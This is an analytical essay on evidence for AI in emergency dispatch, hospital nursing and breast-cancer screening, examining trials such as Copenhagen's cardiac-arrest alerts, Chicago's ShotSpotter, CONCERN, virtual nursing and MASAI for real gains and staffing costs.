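In New Orleans, AI answers some 911 calls under a narrow rule. OPCD, the agency that runs the city's 911 centre, explained the rule in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (August 2026), after a newspaper reported that AI would answer calls in place of people. A car crash on a busy road can prompt many calls about the same event. Once somebody has reported a crash and the centre has notified responders, the AI answers a further call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. The AI tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they are involved or have more information.

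Unlike the other diversion systems, this one removes calls from the queue in which people with emergencies are waiting. It also has an easy baseline to beat, since those callers would otherwise wait for a free operator. There is still a risk that a bystander will say yes and hang up without realising that the dispatcher doesn't know about a second car in the ditch. The centre has used the tool since autumn 2023 and says its compliance team has audited it heavily, but its statement doesn't include an error rate.

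On a non-emergency line, the main danger is that a caller has an emergency but does not recognise it or say so. Centres have built in several safeguards. In Willamette Valley, the AI transfers a caller who says "dispatcher" three times, and transfers at once if it detects a gunshot in the background. In Clark County, Washington, the AI passes the details it has gathered to the call taker with the call, so the caller need not start again, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*. CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls* reports that when reporters rang the Wisconsin county's system about chest pain, it transferred them to a dispatcher.

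Chest pain is an easy test because it is on every list of emergencies. It is harder to recognise an assault behind a complaint about noisy neighbours, or a stroke in a confused man asking about his car. Such calls could also be too rare for ordinary audits to find. Brown County, Wisconsin, received about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, according to WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). If one in a thousand concealed an emergency, an AI that recognised 95 per cent of those would miss eight a year, yet it would avoid this mistake on 99.995 per cent of all calls. A random audit of 1,000 recordings would include only about one hidden emergency.

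A centre can look for hidden emergencies among diverted calls more efficiently by matching those calls with ambulances and police cars sent to the same number or address over the next few hours, then listening to the recordings of the matches. It should do the same for calls that people answered before it introduced the AI, because dispatchers miss hidden emergencies too. The comparison should also include time on hold, since an imperfect system that answers at once could still be safer for a man having a stroke who would otherwise have waited 25 minutes.

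### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher who recognises it can tell the caller how to do chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019 to test whether AI alerts would help dispatchers recognise more of these cases. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. During each call, a machine learning model estimated every second, from the words spoken so far, how likely a cardiac arrest was. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system could put a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

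The model processed 169,049 calls but missed a quarter of the centre's calls because its servers were too small. It flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of these were eligible for the trial. The system randomly either showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. The researchers then checked the flagged calls against the national cardiac arrest registry. They excluded false alarms, calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, and several smaller groups, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

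| | Alert hidden (336 calls) | Alert shown (318 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |
| Average time to instructions | 2.48 min | 2.52 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 2.6-point gain in recognition is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. It does show that the alerts did not make dispatchers meaningfully faster.

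The trial had little chance of detecting the ten-point gain it was designed to find. Its designers chose that target because the model had recognised about 10 per cent more arrests than dispatchers in an earlier study. In the trial, dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5 per cent of arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls the model processed, including those it failed to flag, dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent and the model 85 per cent. Many of the arrests dispatchers missed were therefore outside the group in which an alert could help. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, and a centre whose staff recognise fewer arrests might gain more.

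In 22 of the 318 calls, a correct alert was on the screen and the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest, so lack of room for improvement cannot be the whole explanation. False alarms probably contributed. About 18 per cent of the alerts were correct, compared with 56 per cent of dispatchers' own suspicions of cardiac arrest. The alerts were also rare, at about five a day across the centre, so each dispatcher had few chances to learn when to trust them. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, and the researchers say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training.

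The timing suggests that dispatchers waited for the caller to convince them. They recognised an arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and 22 seconds after it would have appeared in the group where alerts were hidden. Acting on every correct alert immediately would have saved those 20 seconds. All the dispatchers took part in both groups, so they may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at calls without them. That would have made the alerts look less useful than they were, but this effect can't be measured from the trial.

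Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The extra ambulances would have amounted to only about three a day, a 2.7 per cent increase in such dispatches. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts were for calls that got the full cardiac arrest response anyway, which suggests that many of those patients were seriously ill. Whether the extra ambulances are worth sending depends on how often the city runs out of them.

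The model predates today's language models, and a current system could well raise fewer false alarms and recognise cardiac arrests sooner. That would address the question of trust, but it would not shorten the dispatcher's work, because a person still has to question the caller and give the instructions. Calls lasted slightly longer when the alert was shown (6.9 minutes against 6.7), although chance could explain the difference. The reason to use such alerts, as with alerts on hospital wards, is to save lives, and a centre should not count on them to free any staff.

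### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

An alert that people do act on can move the shortage to a later stage of the response. ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and street lights, and software that picks out sounds like gunfire and locates them. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording before the alert goes to the police. In Chicago, dispatchers then send officers with the same priority as for a 911 call about a threat to life. The system is appealing because residents report little gunfire, about 12 per cent by one estimate.

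In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) found that after ShotSpotter arrived, dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send an officer to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. For those calls, officers reached the scene 13 per cent later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9 per cent.

Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts, one after another, between January 2017 and May 2018. This let the researchers compare changes in response times over the same months between districts that had just received it and districts that had not. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Topper and Ferrazares estimated that the most urgent calls were delayed by about one minute for dispatch and two for arrival. Police dispatches to medical emergencies were delayed by nearly a minute, which can delay treatment when an ambulance crew has to wait for officers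 to make a scene safe.

According to the draft, ShotSpotter produced about 70 dispatches a day. Each investigation took around 20 minutes and involved 3.35 officers on average, because officers have to search the area for victims, witnesses and evidence. That came to an estimated 75 officer-hours a day, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. The delays were significantly larger on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as would be expected if ShotSpotter caused them by tying up officers.

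These estimates could be off because the city began with the districts that had the most gun violence instead of choosing districts at random. The method assumes that response times in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. New police data centres also opened at about the same time as the rollout and may have affected response times. Arrival times are missing for about 45 per cent of calls, probably because officers did not report reaching the scene. Dispatch times are complete, so the 22 per cent figure is the more reliable of the two.

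Slower responses elsewhere might be acceptable if the alerts reduced shootings. The draft found no significant change in gun-related arrests, the share of gun crimes that police solved or the number of victims, while the city was paying an estimated $8.9 million a year for the system. But Topper and Ferrazares could not establish whether a ShotSpotter dispatch was more or less productive than a 911 dispatch. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* considers many common complaints about the technology unfounded, but still advises police departments to check before adopting the system that they have the staff to respond to the additional alerts. The published paper reaches the same practical conclusion.

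### Who gains the time and who pays for it

Diverting calls relieves emergency dispatchers when they would otherwise have answered those calls and the calls do not come back to them. If a centre has a separate non-emergency team, as San Diego plans, the AI mostly frees that team. The gain is largest during surges, when a storm or a crash produces dozens of similar calls and every operator is busy. On a quiet night the system may make no noticeable difference, because dispatchers have time for the calls anyway.

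Managers decide how to use the freed time. The director of Brown County's centre said its new system "will not impact staffing levels" and would add capacity at busy times. Maintaining staffing levels matters because a centre that removes posts as calls fall loses its cover for the next storm or software outage. Staff do not always welcome such systems. In Onondaga County, New York, a union has sued to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls, as Moss (2026) reports in *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*.

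Alerts during a call will rarely relieve dispatchers, because each alert is one more thing to consider. They can still be worthwhile if they help dispatchers recognise emergencies they would have missed and if responders are free to go. Before buying a system, a centre can estimate the responder time it would need by multiplying the expected alerts per day by the number of responders per alert and the time each responder spends on it. Copenhagen would have needed about three extra urgent ambulance runs a day, and Chicago needed 75 officer-hours. The centre should then compare its estimate with the hours responders have free at the busiest time of day, because a daily average doesn't show the evenings when every car is already out.

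Diversion can also take up responders' time. When callers wait 25 minutes on hold, some give up, and an AI that answers at once will receive complaints from people who would have hung up. Some of those people need help and will benefit. But if each complaint about a noisy party or a stray dog becomes a job for a patrol car or an animal control officer, the dispatch centre's figures will improve while another agency's queue grows. A trial of diversion should therefore count the jobs sent to police and other services, as well as the calls that dispatchers no longer answer.

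## Nursing: early warnings, remote nurses and paperwork

Hospital wards have to look after the patients they have, whereas dispatch centres can send some callers to a web page, so hospitals use AI on wards mainly to flag patients who are getting worse and to draft nurses' records. Many hospitals have also brought in nurses who work by video from another site. All of these measures compete for money with hiring more ward nurses, which is a simpler remedy.

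### What another bedside nurse does

*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken and colleagues, 2014) covered about 420,000 surgical patients in 300 hospitals. The odds of dying within 30 days of admission were 7 per cent higher for each extra patient per nurse. Hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment or better doctors, so this comparison cannot prove that staffing caused the difference in deaths.

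Stronger evidence comes from Queensland, Australia, which in 2016 limited many public wards to an average of four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) followed 27 hospitals covered by the law and 28 others. The odds of death fell by 11 per cent in the covered hospitals and did not change significantly in the others. Each one-patient reduction in a nurse's workload was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of death and a 3 per cent shorter stay. The state did not choose the hospitals at random, but the estimate for deaths is close to the European one.

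Hospitals cannot always hire the nurses they want. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* that three hospitals in Taiwan had a total of 2,675 acute beds but could run only 2,195 in May 2025 because they were short of nurses. For such hospitals, the realistic alternative to AI may be keeping beds closed. A hospital that can fill its posts should compare the software with the nurses it would otherwise hire.

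### CONCERN, a warning built on nurses' habits

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before blood pressure or blood tests show it, so they check the patient more often, take a pulse in the middle of the night or add a comment to the chart. Doctors who cover several wards may not notice. CONCERN, a machine learning system developed at Columbia University and its partner hospitals, calculates a risk score from the records of these checks and comments and shows it to the whole team.

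*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that calculates the score from how often nurses record vital signs and comment on them, whether they give as-needed medicines or withhold scheduled ones, how often they write notes, what the notes contain, and the timing of each. A green, yellow or red icon then appears beside the patient's name in the electronic record without interrupting anyone, and a nurse or doctor can click on it to see the reasons for the score. In the 2021 design, 2 to 3 per cent of patients would be red and 20 to 25 per cent yellow.

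The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly chose 37 units whose staff would see the score, while the other 37 carried on as usual (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). Each of the two health systems took part for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis left out patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

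| | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | CONCERN (33,024 admissions) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died, with no other recorded event first | 265 (0.95%) | 181 (0.55%) | 36% lower risk |
| Average stay | 7.2 days | 6.6 days | 8.6% shorter |
| Sepsis as first event | 1,578 (5.7%) | 1,461 (4.4%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned move to intensive care as first event | 377 (1.4%) | 505 (1.5%) | 25% higher risk |

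The raw death rates differ by 42 per cent, while the headline reduction is 36 per cent, mostly because the two figures are calculated differently. The raw rates divide deaths by admissions. The headline figure is a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying shift by shift, using 12-hour shifts, and assigns each death to the unit where the patient spent most of that shift. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar factors only moved the reduction from 36.4 to 35.6 per cent. NEJM Clinician calculates one death avoided for every 250 patients.

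Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2 per cent reduction in length of stay, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 means a reduction of 8.6 per cent. The unadjusted averages, 157.9 and 172.7 hours, also differ by 8.6 per cent. A hospital estimating its own savings should use the lower figure.

The five possible outcomes (discharged alive, death, cardiac arrest, sepsis and an unplanned move to intensive care) add up exactly to the number of admissions in each group, so the death count includes only patients who died without having one of the other events first. About 2,100 patients in each group had another event first, and the main results do not show how many of them died later. Since staff who saw the score sent more people to intensive care, some patients might have been counted as moves to intensive care instead of deaths, even though they later died there.

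This could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. At the usual-care rate, about 447 patients in the CONCERN group would have had an unplanned move to intensive care, but 505 did. If all 58 extra patients had later died, the group would have had 239 deaths, still fewer than the 314 expected at the usual-care rate. A buyer should ask for the total deaths in each group, regardless of what happened to the patient first, because those figures would settle the question.

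The staffing studies are another reason to expect a smaller effect in practice. If each patient taken off a nurse's load lowers the odds of death by 7 per cent, a 36 per cent reduction would be like taking six patients off every nurse, when day nurses in Queensland had only four on average. The comparison is rough, because the trial excluded many patients whose deaths nobody could have prevented. The trial also randomised only 74 units, and by chance 12 intensive care units went to usual care and nine to CONCERN, a difference the researchers adjusted for. The confidence interval runs from a 22 per cent reduction to a 47 per cent one, and it would be prudent to plan on the low end.

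Columbia University Irving Medical Center's press release, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, also presents detection "nearly two days earlier" as a finding of the trial. That figure comes from an earlier analysis of past records, in which CONCERN flagged patients 42 hours before a widely used score based on vital signs did.

### The warning depends on nurses having time

The trial did not measure nursing hours, so CONCERN may save lives without relieving nurses. When stays get shorter, a busy hospital fills the freed beds. If stays fall by 8.6 per cent and every bed is refilled at once, about 9 per cent more patients pass through, each needing an admission and a discharge. The extra transfers to intensive care also use staff and beds. Liu, who summarised the trial for doctors on the website JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before introducing such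 a system.

The system also relies on what nurses record. A nurse with four patients may go back to one who looks slightly grey and take another blood pressure reading, which raises that patient's score. A nurse with eight may have the same worry but no time to act on it, so the chart looks like that of a patient nobody is worried about, and the icon can stay green. A hospital that cut nursing posts because of CONCERN's results would reduce the observations its warnings depend on.

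Late charting can weaken the signal even when nurses do the checks. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that staff may wait longer to enter vital signs as a shift gets busier. Charting habits also differ between units and between nurses on the same unit, so a score that works well on one ward may be less accurate on another.

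The trial took place during the pandemic, when hospitals were badly short of nurses, and outcomes still improved, so the system evidently does not need ideal staffing. But the trial compared units with and without the score, so it does not show how the benefit changes as patients per nurse increase. A hospital could check this in its own records by comparing its best- and worst-staffed shifts to see what share of patients who had a cardiac arrest were still rated green a few hours before.

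A warning is also of little use when staff already know about the danger but have nobody to send, as on Kenneth Morris's ward in Hull.

### Remote nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, had nurses away from the ward read alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme. A model calculated each patient's risk from the electronic record. When the risk crossed a threshold, a remote nurse reviewed the record and passed the findings to the hospital's rapid-response team, which goes to patients who suddenly get worse.

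Like ShotSpotter in Chicago, the system went live in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who crossed the threshold at hospitals with and without it. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16 per cent lower where the system was running. Comparing patients at the same level of risk strengthens the study, but the hospitals did not get the system in random order, and other care may have improved over the same years.

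The remote nurses are also reviewers, but they can read a record without interrupting bedside care, whereas Copenhagen's dispatchers had to judge each alert while talking to a caller. Ward nurses deal with fewer false alarms, and a flagged patient is less likely to go unnoticed when the ward is busy. The remote nurses' work also takes time, so to work out whether such a programme saves nursing hours overall, a hospital should add their hours to the rapid-response team's and subtract the hours the ward no longer spends on alerts.

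RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey sends its alerts straight to rapid-response teams. Its system recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. A study led by one of RWJBarnabas's vice presidents links the system to lower mortality, but that link alone does not prove that the alerts saved lives. It also does not show whether direct alerts work better or worse than alerts a nurse screens first, so the value of that screening remains uncertain.

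### Remote nursing moves the work

Kaiser's remote nurses had one narrow task. What hospitals usually call virtual nursing is broader: a registered nurse in a command centre or at home appears on a screen in the patient's room and may take an admission history, explain discharge instructions or watch someone who might fall. Remote nursing is not AI in itself. It moves human work elsewhere, and the total falls only if the remote nurse does the work faster or saves someone from repeating it. Vendors now sell it with AI monitoring, such as cameras that detect a patient climbing out of bed, but results that remote nurses achieved without AI are not evidence that the AI helps.

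Bedside nurses have mixed opinions of working with remote nurses. For *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*, Muir, Maye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 880 bedside nurses in 418 US hospitals between December 2023 and March 2024. In the survey, 57 per cent said remote nurses had not reduced their workload, including 10 per cent who said it had increased, and only 8 per cent said it had fallen a lot. On quality of care, 53 per cent thought it had improved, though only 11 per cent thought it had improved a lot.

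Nurses described how the extra help can add work. A remote nurse who sees a confused patient trying to stand has to ring someone on the ward, who then has to go to the room. One nurse complained of 50 such calls. Others had to correct records or repeat explanations to patients who had not trusted the remote nurse on the screen. But some loved not having to do admissions paperwork, and remote nurses sometimes caught mistakes, such as a drip running at the wrong rate.

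The most serious complaint was about staffing. "Management is trying to count them in the floor staffing ratio," wrote one nurse, who would rather have another person on the ward. On a ward with 24 patients and six nurses, each nurse has four patients. If a remote nurse replaces one of the six but still counts towards the ratio, the official figure stays at four while each bedside nurse has 4.8. By the European estimate, that would raise the odds of death by about 5 per cent unless the remote nurse's work made up for it. To replace the lost 12-hour shift, the remote nurse would have to save each of the five remaining nurses 144 minutes.

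Muir and colleagues did not measure how many hospitals count remote nurses this way. They had only about two respondents per hospital and could not link the answers to patient outcomes. Muir told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the team also lacked details of how each hospital had set up its programme.

### Why the studies disagree

*Solving a shortage with virtual nurses*, from the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School, reports a more favourable result. It compares 28,000 inpatient stays at two East Coast hospitals, one of which introduced remote nurses for admissions and discharges. At that hospital, stays became more than 7 per cent shorter and readmissions fell by about 2 per cent. Because each group had only one hospital, any other change at the hospital with remote nurses could be mistaken for an effect of remote nursing.

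For an overstretched hospital, the average result matters less than how results varied with the unit's workload and the nurses' experience. Stays fell by 11.8 per cent on units running at 50 to 75 per cent of capacity when the patient arrived. On busier units, which most need relief, the researchers found no significant gain. Bedside staff there may have been too busy to act on a well-prepared admission, although splitting the data into smaller groups also makes a real effect harder to detect. Results improved only when the remote nurse had more experience than the bedside nurse. This is a problem for a hospital short of senior staff, unless it can bring back nurses who have retired or can no longer do the physical work.

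*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) summarises another evaluation, which found no significant differences between remote nursing and usual care. Stays were 0.2 days shorter on average, with a confidence interval from 0.57 days shorter to 0.17 days longer. That range includes a 7 per cent cut in a five-day stay, or 0.35 days, so the finding does not clearly conflict with the North Carolina result. For deaths, the interval runs from about 3 fewer per 1,000 patients to 12 more, which is too wide to show whether the programme was safe.

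*Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting* (Gorbenko, Bailon and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about a pilot on one 35-bed unit at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Bedside nurses were wary at first but came to like it, and felt that it reduced their paperwork and overtime. However, they still had to do some of the work meant for the remote nurses. The remote nurses could not print on the unit, so a bedside nurse had to find the discharge papers and print them. Admitting a patient through an interpreter could take more than an hour by video instead of half an hour, so some bedside nurses did those admissions themselves. Seventeen of the 33 people approached did not take part, and those who did included managers with a stake in the project.

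The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Once a remote nurse has finished an admission history, the bedside nurse can move on, but watching for falls is ongoing and bedside staff have to respond to every alarm. In Muir's survey, observation was the most common use of remote nurses, reported by 53 per cent of respondents, while 45 per cent reported admissions and discharges. The North Carolina and Mount Sinai programmes concentrated on admissions and discharges. In a third arrangement, at the Mayo Clinic, experienced remote nurses advised bedside staff and monitored patients, and Gorbenko and colleagues report that this made no difference to safety or outcomes.

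Khairat and Clipper (2025) comment on Muir's survey in *Virtual Nursing and the Future of Workforce Sustainability*. They point out that a remote nurse who cannot write directly in the patient's record creates work for someone else, and that ward staff may trust an outside contractor's nurses less than they trust their own colleagues.

The studies also measured different things. Shorter stays can leave bedside nurses feeling just as busy, because new patients fill the empty beds and admissions and discharges take a lot of work. A hospital that wants to relieve its bedside nurses should therefore measure how long their work takes as well as how long patients stay.

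### AI that writes the notes

AI does replace some human effort in documentation. It drafts an entry from what a nurse says, or from data that software pulls from several hospital systems, and the nurse then checks the draft.

*Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which observers followed 52 nurses in 14 German care homes through whole morning shifts, before and about eight weeks after the homes introduced a dictation app. Documentation time fell from 54 to 39 minutes a shift. The adjusted saving was 15 minutes, which is 28 per cent of documentation time but only about 3 per cent of an eight-hour shift. Nurses spent roughly 13 minutes less on writing entries and 2 minutes less on rough notes, but about 2 minutes more on checking entries and looking things up. The nurses estimated the saving at 31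 minutes, about twice what the observers recorded.

The study had no control group, and the observers worked for the company that makes the app. Nurses also rated their records as less complete and of lower quality than before, although the researchers tested so many questions that those drops could be due to chance. Nobody audited the records, so some of the saving may have come from nurses writing less.

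In the three Taiwanese hospitals, Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the notes that nurses prepare for the next shift. Before its introduction, the notes took an average of 3.45 to 4.32 minutes per patient, depending on the hospital and shift. Afterwards they took 1.17 to 2.54 minutes, including the nurse's review. Chen and colleagues estimate that this saved 474 to 981 hours a month. That is about two to four eight-hour shifts a day across all three hospitals, which would help but would not be enough to reopen many of the 480 closed beds.

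The baseline covered a single month, so changes in patients or staff could have affected the comparison. The short times also raise the question of whether the review was nominal. A handover note can cover blood tests, scans, wounds, surgery and recommended care, and a nurse who approves one in just over a minute cannot have compared much of it with the original records. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it would not give the nurse more time to find the ones that remain. Gathering the information by hand is slow, but it is how a nurse learns what has changed. A nurse in Muir's survey made the same objection to remote admissions, which save time "but then you don't really know your patient".

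At Bon Secours Mercy Health, a US hospital group, software that listens to nurses as they work saved each nurse 20.6 minutes per 12-hour shift, according to HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing*. The published account also gives a figure of 36.3 minutes, but that is a projection of the saving if every unit matched the best ones. Its lead author has since become chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which sells software of this kind. At 20.6 minutes each, it takes 35 nurses to free up one 12-hour shift. On a ward of six, the saving is about two hours, spread across six people's shifts, so a manager cannot remove a post on that basis.

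None of these studies tracked how nurses used the time they saved. They could have spent it with patients, taken a proper break, gone home on time or looked after an extra patient, and only some of those would improve care. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* offers limited evidence from clinicians who see patients by appointment. It reports about 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day and half an extra visit a week. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra visits used about 15 of the 80 minutes saved in a five-day week, and the other 65 went to something else.

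University of Wisconsin's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time* describes a trial that should give better evidence on the time saved. The trial is still enrolling and aims to measure documentation time and staff wellbeing among about 250 nurses and nursing assistants, whose units will get the software in week 8, 11 or 14, in random order. A hospital running its own trial could also have observers record time at the bedside, missed checks, breaks and overtime. It should keep the number of patients per nurse fixed during the trial, because otherwise managers may fill the saved time with extra patients before anyone has measured it.

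If AI enters vital signs as soon as a nurse reads them aloud, a system like CONCERN could give its warning sooner on a hectic shift. But if software produces notes and readings for every patient at regular intervals, extra entries no longer show that a nurse is worried, which is the signal the system relies on. A hospital that combines these tools should recheck the accuracy of its warnings and keep a way for nurses to raise the alarm themselves.

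## Cancer screening: replacing one of two human readers

In breast screening, AI can remove a whole step of human work, the second reading of a mammogram, whereas drafting tools save a nurse a few minutes a shift. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the two image-based tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit, since both have randomised trials.

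### Two readers for every mammogram

In Germany's programme, a radiographer takes two X-ray images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for ultrasound, further imaging or a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this process. For every 1,000 women, the radiologists discussed 118 cases at a conference, recalled 42 women, recommended a biopsy for 10 and found cancer in 6.

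The second reader catches some, but not all, of the cancers that the first one misses. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from 2011 to 2016 in which the German programme detected about 70 per cent of cancers. Double reading also takes twice the labour, nearly all of it spent on healthy women, as Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. Many programmes are already short of radiologists, and recent guidelines that extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies will bring them more scans.

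AI can sort scans by risk instead of replacing one reader on every scan. Low-risk scans then get one human reader, and high-risk scans still get two. This keeps the second reader for the scans where another opinion is most likely to change the decision.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers tested using AI to sort scans by risk in a randomised trial called MASAI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first 80,000 women, aged 40 to 80, screened at four sites from April 2021. After imaging, software randomly assigned each woman to ordinary double reading or to the AI route. On the AI route, the Transpara system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the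 system also marked suspicious areas.

| | Double reading (40,024 women) | AI route (39,996 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |
| Women recalled | 817 | 861 |
| Cancers found | 203 | 244 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 614 | 617 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings, and the totals imply that at least five in six women had their scans read by only one radiologist. The AI group found 41 more cancers with almost no extra false alarms, though at that stage of the trial the difference in cancers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial of nearly 106,000 women, the detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

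The trial tested sorting and marking together, so it does not show how much each contributed. A programme that used AI only to drop second readings, without marking suspicious areas for the remaining reader, might not get the same results.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

When a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the woman gets an all-clear and the screening figures look normal. The mistake is discovered only if she later finds a lump or develops other symptoms. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes these cancers as more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening. Some of them grew after the scan, so even perfect reading would not prevent every interval cancer.

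A higher detection rate is weaker evidence of safety, because some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. Of the 41 extra cancers in MASAI's first analysis, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would become dangerous, but others would not, and a woman with a harmless one gets treatment she doesn't need. If AI helps radiologists find more harmless cancers but they still miss as many dangerous ones, the detection rate rises and the interval cancer rate does not change.

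Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the interval cancer results for the whole trial in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI route had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and double reading had 1.76, or about 82 cases against 93. The AI route also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or had spread locally (38 against 48).

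The researchers set out to show that the AI route was not meaningfully worse, meaning that it led to no more than 20 per cent more interval cancers. The estimate was 12 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The AI route therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. If the true figure were 18 per cent more, the AI route would add about one interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

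Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sensitivity rises when radiologists find more cancers of any kind, including harmless ones. If the interval cancer rate had not fallen, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78 per cent.

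### PRAIM: a rollout without random assignment

The PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 12 German sites and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two people still read every scan. Radiologists could choose, case by case, to use software made by the company Vara, which tagged about 57 per cent of scans as normal in the list of waiting cases. The software also had a safety net for the 1.5 per cent of scans it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of those scans to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to decide again. The alert came only after the first judgement, so readers had to form their own view before they saw the AI's assessment.

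The safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 scans. They changed their minds on 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. After adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, while recall rates were about the same.

The adjustment matters a lot because some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that compared scans with the same tag and the same readers. The AI group had a higher recall rate than the comparison group before adjustment (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and a slightly lower one afterwards. Most of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. The team, which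 included Vara employees, had not yet counted interval cancers. PRAIM therefore supports MASAI's finding on detection across many more radiologists and machines, but provides less evidence about safety.

### From readings to radiologists' hours

MASAI counted readings, which can fall by much more than reading time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). This would halve the initial human readings but cut reading time by only an estimated 32 per cent, because people would still have to settle disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader, and those cases take longer.

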